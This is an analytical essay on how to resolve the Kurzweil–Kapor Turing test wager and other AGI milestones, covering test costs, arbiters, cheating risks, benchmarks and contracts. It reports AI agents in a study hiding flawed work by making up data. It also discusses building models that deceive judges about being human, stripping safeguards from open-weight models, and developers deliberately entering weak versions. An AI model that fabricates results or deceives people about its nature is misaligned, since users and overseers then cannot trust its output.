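No test session for the Kurzweil–Kapor wager appears to have taken place yet. The bet's page showed no result in April 2026, and Manifold's *Markets by Daniel Reeves* still listed a market on it as open in June, with 985 traders and a 54% chance of a pass. A failed early session would not have changed either page, because Kurzweil can keep trying until the end of 2029, but people would probably have noticed such a session.

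Whoever calls a session chooses the computer, but Kurzweil's rules don't specify who calls the final session in 2029, so they don't settle who chooses the most important entrant. Kapor's representative on the committee could use up the early sessions on weak computers, though having to raise the money makes this unlikely. The committee could prevent it by agreeing that Kurzweil's side always chooses the computer, since only his side needs a computer to pass.

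### The missing entrant

Kurzweil's side may have trouble finding a suitable computer. Many companies train their chatbots to admit that they are AI, so even a system that could do all the work of an office might fail the test if a judge asked whether it was human.

One trader in Manifold's "high quality" Turing test market sold their shares because a pass would require somebody to run the test and somebody to build a powerful model that is "deeply misaligned", in the sense that it deceives people. They expected a delay of years, until a less careful developer built one. Another trader thought nobody would ever train an AI to lie that well, so Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the bet. In Manifold's market *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, a trader expected a test of deception to detect AGI "a year or two late".

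These traders probably overstate the difficulty. Jones and Bergen needed only a persona prompt to get commercial models through their short tests. Zhang and colleagues disabled LLaMA's safeguards themselves, which they could do because LLaMA is an open-weight model that anyone can download and alter. If companies refuse to enter their best systems, somebody can adapt an open-weight model, and the delay will depend mostly on how far such models lag behind the best closed ones.

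Somebody still has to adapt a machine to face experts for two hours, by giving it a detailed and consistent past, believable typing speeds and a way to hide what it knows. This work leaves the developer with no product to sell. Hobbyists did this kind of work for the Loebner Prize because there was something to win. The wager's stakes go to charity and the Metaculus questions have no prize, so neither rewards developers. A prize for the developer would be the most direct remedy.

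A prize would also pay people to make a machine that deceives well, and one trader on Manifold called building such an AGI perhaps "foolish and dangerous". Organisers can reduce the danger by requiring the developer to keep the adapted version offline except during tests, but some danger would remain because anyone who has learned to build one such machine can build another.

### "Has passed" and "could pass"

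If nobody enters a machine, an AI may be able to pass the test even though none has. Most people who ask about human-level AI care about whether one could pass, because a system that can do a person's job affects that person whether or not judges have tested it.

Manifold's "high quality" market and the question on the first general AI system can resolve without a test, but both require the system to exist. It isn't enough that a company could easily build one by leaving out the training that makes its model honest.

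Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a check, which they credit to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which the question writer imagines asking someone who can see the future whether the criteria were met. That person could see whether a test took place and what the judges decided. But if nobody held a test, they would see no event that settles whether some machine could have passed one.

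A guess about whether a model could pass can be badly wrong. GPT-4.5 lost most of its short games until it had a persona prompt, so anyone judging it by its usual behaviour would have said it couldn't pass. "Could pass" might refer to the product as sold, the product with new instructions or a retrained version, and each reading can give a different date.

A question about ability is also hard to resolve as "no". At the deadline, a believer can always claim that some untested system would have passed, and the sceptic can't prove otherwise. Metaculus warns against questions with no clear way to reach a "no", because they can realistically only resolve as "yes" or be annulled. Questions that demand a lot of proof lean towards "no", which Metaculus sometimes accepts as long as both results are possible. A question that depends on a test nobody is obliged to hold leans very strongly towards "no".

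One compromise is to require a real test but base the answer on when the system existed. A prediction for 2029 could accept a test held during 2030 if an independent party had stored a fixed copy of the system and its instructions before the end of 2029. For a question that asks for a date, the organisers could test older versions once a system has passed. If a model from March 2029 passes that November, and its predecessor from June 2028 passes too, the answer becomes June 2028. However, each older version needs its own full test, and the method doesn't cover systems that nobody tests.

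### What a test costs

The table compares the human time that three designs need, at assumed rates of $20 an hour for laypeople and $200 for experts. It leaves out recruitment, software and supervision.

| Design | Person-hours | Pay | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,023 five-minute games with laypeople | About 170 | $3,400 | How often laypeople take each of several machines for a person in a short chat | Whether a machine survives long or expert questioning |
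| One three-trial session of the wager | 126 | $2,520 for laypeople, $25,200 for experts | Who wins the bet, once the committee has decided how to combine the trials | Whether the machine matches people, because nine verdicts leave too much to luck |
| 155 two-hour, three-party games with experts | 620 | $124,000 | Whether experts choose the machine nearly half the time, within a ten-point margin | Whether the machine can do a month's work |

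Each five-minute game occupies a judge and a foil, so 1,023 games take about 170 person-hours (1,023 × 2 × 5 minutes). In one trial of the wager, the judges spend a total of 24 hours on interviews and the three foils spend a total of 18 hours answering, which makes 42 person-hours per trial and 126 for three trials. An expert game takes two people two hours each, so 155 games take 620 person-hours.

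Each verdict in the wager's session takes 14 hours of human time, compared with four in the expert design and ten minutes in the short games. The session still looks cheap because it uses so few people. With experts, though, one session would cost more than the $20,000 at stake, so neither side could justify it financially.

The $124,000 is a minimum. It assumes the judge divides two hours between the partners. If the judge spends two hours with each, a game takes at least six person-hours and the pay rises to $186,000. If the organisers lose games to faults and misunderstandings as often as Temtsin and colleagues did, they will have to schedule 176 games to complete 155. A replication with 215 games in each of the two tests would cost $344,000.

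Organisers can save money by stopping a test once the machine can no longer pass. With a ten-point margin, a machine needs 73 wins in 155 games, so its 83rd loss rules out a pass. A machine as weak as GPT-4-Turbo was in the untimed test would reach that point after about 85 games, and stopping there would save about $56,000.

Even $344,000 is small compared with some of the sums that depend on a definition of AGI, such as the $13 billion contract that Microsoft and OpenAI have argued over. The main obstacle for the people with the most at stake is therefore that no one in particular has to pay, rather than the cost itself. Forecasters get the answer free if someone else holds the test, and a developer who pays for it has an interest in the result.

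Recruiting the experts may be harder than paying them. If nobody serves twice, 155 games require 310 experts, each paired with a stranger. Reusing judges would make recruiting easier but increase the number of games needed.

The people who make a prediction can solve part of this problem by depositing the cost of the test with a neutral organisation on the first day, so that neither side can prevent the test by refusing to pay. The wager's rules don't specify who must pay for the final session.

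### The Turing Hotel

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* describes a cheaper arrangement, in which people join from their own phones or laptops whenever they like. A program called the RoomManager puts four participants in a chat room under the names A, B, C and D. They talk for three minutes on any subject, and then each of them, human or machine, judges which of the others are human. The program then assigns them to new rooms.

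The 17 people in the first experiment met 19 AI participants, which ran on four fairly small open models. The paper compares people's 72% accuracy with a 12.5% chance of guessing everyone in a room correctly, but its other figures suggest that the 72% counts each partner separately. Only half of the partners people labelled human were human, and people identified 66% of the humans. If all these figures come from the same set of labels, the number of mistakes equals the number of humans, so a person who labelled everyone a machine would also have scored 72%.

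The AI participants could also be recognized by how much they wrote, since each sent about 3.5 times as many messages as a person did. Thirteen of the 17 people worked in computing. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well current systems imitate people, but its arrangement could be useful.

The hotel's main advantage is that it can stay open. A wager that depends on a single event fails if nobody organises it, whereas a permanent service only needs enough guests. Developers could enter each new model, and judges could practise there. The designers also want outsiders to be able to audit the results, because the owner of a commercial platform controls the experiment, the data and the analysis.

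The arrangement also saves human time, because each person both judges and answers. Suppose two experts and one machine share a room for two hours, and each expert has to say which of the other two is the machine. One room takes four person-hours and produces two verdicts, so 155 verdicts need 78 rooms and $62,400, half the cost of the expert design in the table. But the two verdicts from a room will often agree, and with a correlation of 0.2 between them, the organisers would need 93 rooms and $74,400. The machine could also watch how the experts write and copy them, which it can't do in a private interview.

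An open service is easy to manipulate. The hotel's network verifies which account sent a message, but not whether a person typed it. The RoomManager has no record of which guests are human, so it can't treat them differently, but it also can't detect a person who lets a chatbot answer. A developer's friends could join as judges and vote for the machine they recognise. Organisers could use such a service for practice and for rejecting weak candidates, and hold the deciding test with people whose identities they have checked.

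### Who should rule

An arbiter may have to decide whether a test was valid, whether a foil broke the rules, or what an unclear phrase means. Even simple bets can need one. Gil recounts that in 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for less than $100 by the end of 2021. When the time came, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant, as selling or as "regularly". They chose an arbiter, who was still unsure of the decision after making it.

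Each side has a representative on the wager's three-member committee who can see how the committee reaches its decisions and will notice a rule that favours the other side. But if these two always vote for their own side, the third member decides everything, so choosing that member is nearly the same as choosing a single arbiter. The committee could also deadlock over how to break deadlocks, so the parties should have specified a majority vote in 2002.

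Metaculus's administrators are neutral in the dispute and treat resolution criteria much like a contract. This makes their rulings predictable but sometimes unsatisfying. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* says Metaculus fairly often resolves a question against the apparent answer because of what most people consider a technicality. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that prediction market traders have a rude word for someone who made a good prediction but lost because of the details of the resolution criteria.

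Metaculus also normally rejects any question that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough. If messages came at the pace of Jones and Bergen's longer games and averaged 20 words, the transcripts of 155 two-hour games would contain about 1.1 million words. Reading them would take about 76 hours, roughly 300 times the normal limit, so in practice the administrators would have to trust the organisers' report.

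The same guidelines forbid questions that let their authors decide the result. Yet both of the site's main questions on general AI provide for a committee of the author and two experts the author chooses. Unlike the wager's committee, this one has no member from the other side, so it protects forecasters less. Only an administrator can formally resolve the question, whatever the committee decides.

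On Manifold, a market's creator usually decides how it resolves, which is quick and lets ordinary people ask questions without writing a contract. But creators can leave the site. One made 25 markets with the same loose definition of AGI and different dates, including *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, and then deleted their account. A moderator then proposed stricter definitions, including the long, adversarial Turing test and a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could take over a remote job.

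The moderator had bet heavily against AGI in these markets and said so. He expected the remote-worker definition to be harder to satisfy, so choosing it would have helped his own bets. Some traders called the Turing test useless for the purpose, and one asked why anybody should change the criteria just because the creator had left. The moderator was right to disclose his bets, but someone with no stake in the markets should have written the proposal.

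Manifold's moderators correct a creator who rules plainly against the criteria, but they let a ruling stand if it can be defended, even weakly. If a creator profits greatly from an ambiguous ruling, Manifold's guidance is to give them the benefit of the doubt the first time, with a warning, unless the fraud is very obvious. That policy may be sensible for someone who runs hundreds of small markets, but it is a poor one for the first AGI because that event happens only once.

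For an important prediction, the best of these models may be what Metaculus calls a Resolution Council, a person or group named in the criteria to settle a particular question. Metaculus can replace a member who is unavailable. It reserves councils for questions it thinks could be in the top 1% for impact, and a dated prediction of human-level AI might well be one. Members should not bet on the result or work for a developer, and they should be able to pay someone to check the evidence.

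The arbiter needs more freedom when the question's wording is likely to miss what people care about. Gil argues that some ambiguity can help in such cases, because a trusted arbiter can then follow the spirit of the question. A precise test leaves less need for this. The arbiter of a Turing test should have wide discretion over cheating and accidents, which nobody can list in advance, but none over the pass mark.

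The criteria should also cover what happens if the organiser no longer exists. Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, a market on the wager, accepts an equivalent test if the Long Bets site is gone, and lets moderators rule or void the market if the outcome is ambiguous. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* suggests counting an unclear event as, say, 75% "yes". In a $20,000 wager, the "yes" side would then receive $15,000 and the "no" side $5,000. This could suit a case where a machine passes but a few foils turn out to have used chatbots. It would also give both sides a reason to argue over every irregularity, so the arbiter should use it only when there is no time to repeat the test.

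### Bribes, hidden helpers and transcripts

A betting market can give people a reason to interfere with the event they are betting on. Gil relays a story about a market on how many tweets the rapper Soulja Boy would post in a week. Deleting tweets lowered the count, so somebody paid him a couple of hundred dollars during a live broadcast and promised more if he deleted many. Several people made over $10,000.

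A small panel is easy to corrupt. If the wager uses the same three judges in every trial, two dishonest ones can pass the computer every time, on both the labels and the ranking. In the 155-game design, a machine that would win 62 games with honest judges needs 11 more, so a briber would have to bribe 11 judges who would otherwise have identified it. Organisers can make this harder by assigning judges at random on the day. They should also bar judges, foils and staff from betting on the result, and ask them to declare any work for AI companies.

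A developer may want its system to pass or to fail. A pass is good publicity for a small company, but a large one may not want its product to be known for impersonating people well, and could deliberately enter a weak version. The organisers should therefore choose the version and its instructions together with the developer, and try them out first on judges who won't take part in the actual test.

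The best AI systems usually run in the developer's own data centre, where organisers can't easily see whether a person is helping. An independent observer there could record everything that enters and leaves the system, save the settings and random numbers used for each reply, and later rerun a sample of the conversations. If no person interfered, the system should produce the same words, apart from small differences that the hardware can cause. The organisers need to agree on this before the test, because the developer can't recover unsaved settings afterwards.

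A supervisor can watch the human foils type and keep their phones out of the room. The foils then can't take part from home, which adds travel costs.

After the replication, the organisers should publish every transcript and verdict and the machine's instructions, so that outsiders can check whether judges asked real follow-up questions and whether foils made an effort. If they published earlier, another developer could train a system on the transcripts, and the judges in the replication could learn to recognise the machine's style. The organisers can give the arbiter sealed copies on the day of the test.

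Two hours of conversation may also contain private facts about a foil's health or family. The organisers should tell foils before they start that strangers will read what they write, and should remove names and addresses. Foils who fear publication may hold back the personal details that would show they are human, which helps the machine. Kurzweil's rules let foils invent a past, which protects their privacy but loses some of the advantage of drawing on a real one. It would be better to let foils mark a few passages as private, which the arbiter could read but the public could not.

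## Milestones that do not rest on a conversation

A rigorous conversation test takes hundreds of experts, and a machine that passes convincingly may still be unable to do a month's work. Forecasters have therefore tied human-level AI to other milestones, such as completing several days of real work, the result of a vote, or a score on a set of puzzles. The table compares the main ones on rigour and feasibility.

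| Milestone | How a system could pass wrongly | What it takes to get a result |
|---|---|---|
| Doing a job | The judge picks an easy job or overlooks faked results | Days of professionals' time for every trial |
| A panel's vote | Members lower their standards or mean different things by AGI | A panel that lasts as long as the question |
| A contract clause | The company that gains from a "yes" influences the answer | A declaration, an examination and a contract that stays in force |
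| A benchmark score | Developers practise on similar tasks or choose a favourable set-up | Computing time |
| Several tests for one system | Developers train one system on exactly those tests | Somebody has to hold every test |
| Imitation between machines | The judging machine is weak | Computing time |

### Doing the job

In Edward Feigenbaum's test, a judge questions a machine about a profession. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) proposes making the machine do the work instead. The subject of his "Turing-AGI Test", either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal the plan beforehand. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback throughout. A machine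 passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

Ng's test can show whether a machine learns a job, responds to criticism and keeps track of its work from one day to the next, which two hours of conversation can't. It might still miss the weakness of the imagined system of 2030, which lost track of any project longer than a week. Ng asks only for a "multi-day" experience, so a judge who chose three days could pass that system.

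Despite the test's name, a machine can pass without seeming human. It can work at inhuman speed and admit to being an AI, so it won't fail for imitating people badly. Ng chose this pass rule because developers now mainly want systems that do useful work rather than fool judges.

Ng doesn't specify the number of trials, the margin or who rates the work. He defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, but his pass rule refers to "the work task", which could be a single job. Organisers could instead draw jobs at random from a long list. A machine that can do 90% of the listed jobs has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at 29 in a row, so 29 successes would be good evidence that it can do more than 90%.

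Such tests are expensive. Suppose reviewers compare the machine's work with a professional's and choose the better, and the organisers want a ten-point margin. They need about 155 comparisons, the same number as for conversations. If each comparison takes a professional and a judge three eight-hour days apiece, the total is 7,440 person-hours, or about $1.5 million at $200 an hour. The two-hour conversations with experts cost $124,000 at the same rate. Each conversation can also touch on 30 subjects, while several days of work may cover only one job.

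The reviewers in a work test also need to check the sources and intermediate files behind the finished product. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and AI agents on the same tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents' work was worse, and they often hid its defects by making up data. Newer agents may do better work, but a reviewer who sees only the final report still can't tell whether its numbers are real.

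### Every task, and more cheaply

Surveys of AI researchers often ask about "high-level machine intelligence". Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute quote a definition based on a survey that Grace and colleagues published in 2017. Machines reach this level when they can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

This definition is about replacing workers and, unlike a conversation test, includes cost. A machine that does an accountant's job perfectly but costs ten times the accountant's salary doesn't qualify.

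The definition is almost impossible to check as a milestone, though. Nobody can test every task, and a sceptic can always name another one. The definition also lacks an arbiter. A survey doesn't need one, because nobody has to settle the respondents' answers, but a wager would need a list of occupations, a sample of tasks from each and a rule for comparing costs.

Survey dates for this milestone have changed less than people sometimes suggest. One team in a 2022 forecasting tournament noted that respondents to a survey by the research group AI Impacts expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence in 37 years, compared with 45 years in 2016. Because six years had passed between the two estimates, the expected date moved only two years, from 2061 to 2059.

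### Asking a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports their forecasts of when most panellists will agree that AGI exists. AGI here means AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this agreement comes before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

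The 2050 date assumes that agreement comes by 2100, a condition people leave out when they quote only the date. If there is an 80% chance of agreement by 2100, and half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of agreement by 2050 is about 40%.

A panel can consider evidence that no conversation provides, such as months-long projects, company accounts and changes in employment. It needs no human foils, and developers don't have to submit a machine for testing. The result is easy to check because anyone can count the votes.

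But the votes show only what the panellists think. This question uses a poll of experts to settle whether AGI exists, and Turing rejected opinion polls as a way to settle whether machines think. Panellists may read "every occupation" differently, or raise their standards as they get used to better machines. The result can also change with the membership. If 49 of 100 panellists believe that AGI exists, replacing two sceptics with two believers creates a majority without any change in AI.

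Forecasters also have to predict other people's opinions, and the results are easy to misread. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) criticises a different question, which asked what percentage of panellists would choose each of several scenarios at the end of 2030. An answer of 25% means that a quarter of the panel will choose the scenario, not that it has a 25% chance of coming true. A forecaster could give that answer and still be certain that the scenario won't happen. The question about AGI avoids this confusion because a majority either forms or it doesn't.

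A panel can also consist of one person. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters estimated how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm by 2030, 2050 and 2100 that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median estimates were 1%, about 21% and 75%, while the experts gave 3%, about 46% and 85%. A single arbiter can't deadlock and may apply a more consistent standard than a changing panel. But Bostrom was born in 1973, so a question that runs to 2100 needs a rule for replacing him.

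### Writing it into a contract

Companies with billions of dollars at stake have good reason to define AGI carefully and pay for thorough testing. The best-known attempt is the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traces its changes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft, which would give Microsoft no commercial rights to an AGI. OpenAI's charter described AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but gave no way to measure this.

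According to press reports from December 2024, a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by profit. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits it owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to check than intelligence, but they may not reflect what a system can do. A popular product could earn $100 billion without being able to do most jobs, and a machine that could do every job might earn little if competitors sold equally good ones at cost.

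In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a new procedure in which OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent panel of experts would verify it. Verification would have ended the companies' revenue-sharing agreement. It would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran through 2030. The panel was a better arbiter than either company, but it could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so OpenAI could choose the moment, and it stood to gain from a "yes". Microsoft's announcement didn't include the panel's definition of AGI, so outsiders couldn't have used it for their own predictions.

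The companies confirmed in February 2026 that the definition and procedure were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers from its wording that the clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer an expert panel or any duty for OpenAI to announce AGI.

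The two companies therefore replaced a milestone with calendar dates. By the time Temtsin and colleagues suggested in August 2026 that a Turing test could help settle such contracts, the most famous of those contracts apparently no longer depended on AGI. Anyone who had tied a forecast to the panel's ruling would be in the same position as those who predicted the Loebner silver medal.

A contract clause can measure economic value, which a conversation can't, and it gives somebody a reason to pay to find out whether the milestone has been reached. But the parties can keep the definition secret and remove the clause whenever they both want to.

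### Scoring a benchmark

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. It needs no judges or foils, and organisers can repeat it cheaply for every new model. Ng objects that developers tune their models to published test sets and that any fixed set covers only a narrow part of intelligence.

ARC-AGI-3, one of the more demanding benchmarks, requires AI agents to explore unfamiliar games, work out the rules and goals without instructions, and plan their moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The benchmark tests whether a system can learn something new by trying it, which a typed conversation rarely tests, and a charming persona doesn't help.

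In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two official harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what it can remember. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model keep notes of its own choosing, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The runs cost $26,000 and $19,000, so even the more expensive one cost about a fifth as much as 155 two-hour games with experts.

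Suppose someone had predicted that an AI would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. On these results, the prediction came true with one harness but not the other, even though the model and games were the same. The Standard harness is better for comparing developers because it gives every model the same conditions. The adapter arguably allows a fairer comparison with people, since a person playing the games can remember their own reasoning. Either harness would work if the prediction named it in advance.

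The news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many reports, including its own, wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

The headline understates how much the model mattered. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July that keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation helped Sol, but tripling a score of 7.8% still gives only about 23%.

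The benchmark also shows how quickly a milestone can stop being useful. At the end of July, OpenAI was still explaining why its model scored so badly. Five weeks later, Astra scored close to the maximum on one of the harnesses. ARC Prize used a semi-private set of games, which makes direct preparation harder, but developers can practise on similar games.

Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says the model effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. TNW quotes ARC Prize as "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop as saying the evidence for AGI is lacking. These statements are compatible, because a machine can match people at learning small games without matching them at most intellectual work. A forecaster who had defined AGI as 90% on ARC-AGI-3, with either harness allowed,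 would have had to declare that AGI had arrived, even though the benchmark's makers did not think the evidence supported that.

### Requiring several tests at once

To rule out a narrow success, forecasters can require one system to pass several different tests. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions over four months. One question asked for the date of the first unified AI system to meet four conditions:

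- It can reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test.
- It answers questions from many fields with high competence.
- It is highly competent at interview-level programming problems from a benchmark called APPS.
- It can learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

Suppose a milestone requires a system to pass four tests, and the results are independent. A narrow system with a 20% chance of passing each test has only a 0.16% chance of passing all four. But the requirement also makes a general system more likely to miss the deadline. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test by then, it has only a 41% chance of passing all four.

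The official date of advanced AI is the date on which a system passes the last of the required tests. The question requires the system to be "trained, tested, and publicly known of", so an ability that nobody has tested doesn't count. Developers can run question-answering and programming tests on every new model at little cost, so the two-hour Turing test will probably be the last one passed. If nobody holds that test until 2033, the official date can't be earlier than 2033, even if a system could have met every condition in 2027.

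An incidental test can cause the same delay. Employers don't need a machine that plays *Montezuma's Revenge*, so a developer may never check whether its best model can learn the game within the limit. Metaculus's question on the first general AI system requires assembling a model car instead. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, points out that robotics is lagging, so this bundle of tests could be harder than remote office work. But the bundle is also too easy in one respect, because it doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas. Adding conditions therefore doesn't guarantee that a bundle covers the abilities people care about.

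80,000 Hours also says that the tournament used Metaculus's definition, but the tournament's question includes the Atari game instead of Metaculus's car task. Someone who expects slow progress in robotics should give the two questions different dates.

The tournament also shows how much a forecast depends on the definition. The median date for a machine meeting the four conditions was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. But in a follow-up survey, the superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The comparison is rough because more people answered the survey than the original question, and the survey offered no reward for accuracy. Both sets of forecasts are several years old, and forecasters finished the first set before ChatGPT appeared.

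Requiring any three of the four tests would reduce delays. In the example above, the general system's chance rises from 41% to 82%, and the narrow system's from 0.16% to 2.7%. But developers would then skip the most troublesome test, probably the conversation. It would be better to keep all four and pay for the expensive one in advance.

Requiring a "unified" system doesn't prevent special training either. A developer could train a single network on all four tasks, and it might still fail at a fifth. The organisers could therefore add a secret task, as Ng does, and reveal it only after the developer has handed over the system.

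### From conversation to action

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* extends Turing's idea to any agent that exchanges messages in turns. A copy of agent B judges whether agent A can imitate B. The judge's partner is either another copy of B or A pretending to be B, with equal probability. A passes if the judge's accuracy is at most 50% plus a small allowance, which works like the margin in a human test. The messages could in principle be game moves or machine commands, but the experiments used nine chat models that exchanged only text.

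Comparing the impostor with a genuine copy corrects for a judge's tendency to reject any candidate. GPT-5.4 rejected Gemini 3.1 Pro as an impostor in 36 of 38 trials, but it also rejected 32 of 39 genuine copies of itself. If both kinds of trial count equally, it was right 56% of the time, so Gemini's observed result is within a ten-point allowance of the 50% expected from guessing.

The experiments also suggest that a longer test helps only skilled judges, though the trials were few. Claude Opus 4.6 detected Gemini's imitation 40% of the time after one question and 90% after three or more. When a much weaker model was the judge, extra questions made no difference.

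Style mattered too. Opus recognised a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, in 24 of 25 trials, but in only 7 of 25 after the researchers told it to ignore style and identity and test abilities instead. When they also asked for difficult questions, it succeeded in 15 of 25.

Ranking the models by average score gives roughly the same order as standard leaderboards. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the test measures general intelligence. The test also can't establish human-level AI, because every participant is a machine. Comparing a machine with people would require B to be a person, which would make the procedure an ordinary Turing test.

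An experiment with a humanoid robot comes closer to testing action, because it can include the movement and timing that typed conversation leaves out. In *Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?* (2026), either a person or an AI controlled the same robot, and the 50 participants often struggled to tell which. Sharing a robot hides the operator, as Turing's teleprinter hid the players' voices, but it can also make a person look mechanical, which lowers the standard the AI must meet. The encounters were short, and the researchers have yet to study longer ones.

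Hayes and Ford's objection to imitation applies to action as well. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, the agents wrote programs even for design tasks, while people mostly used on-screen menus and buttons. An observer could easily have told the agents from the people, but a client who needs a poster only cares whether it is good. Ng's rule, which compares the quality of the work, suits such agents better than a test of imitation.
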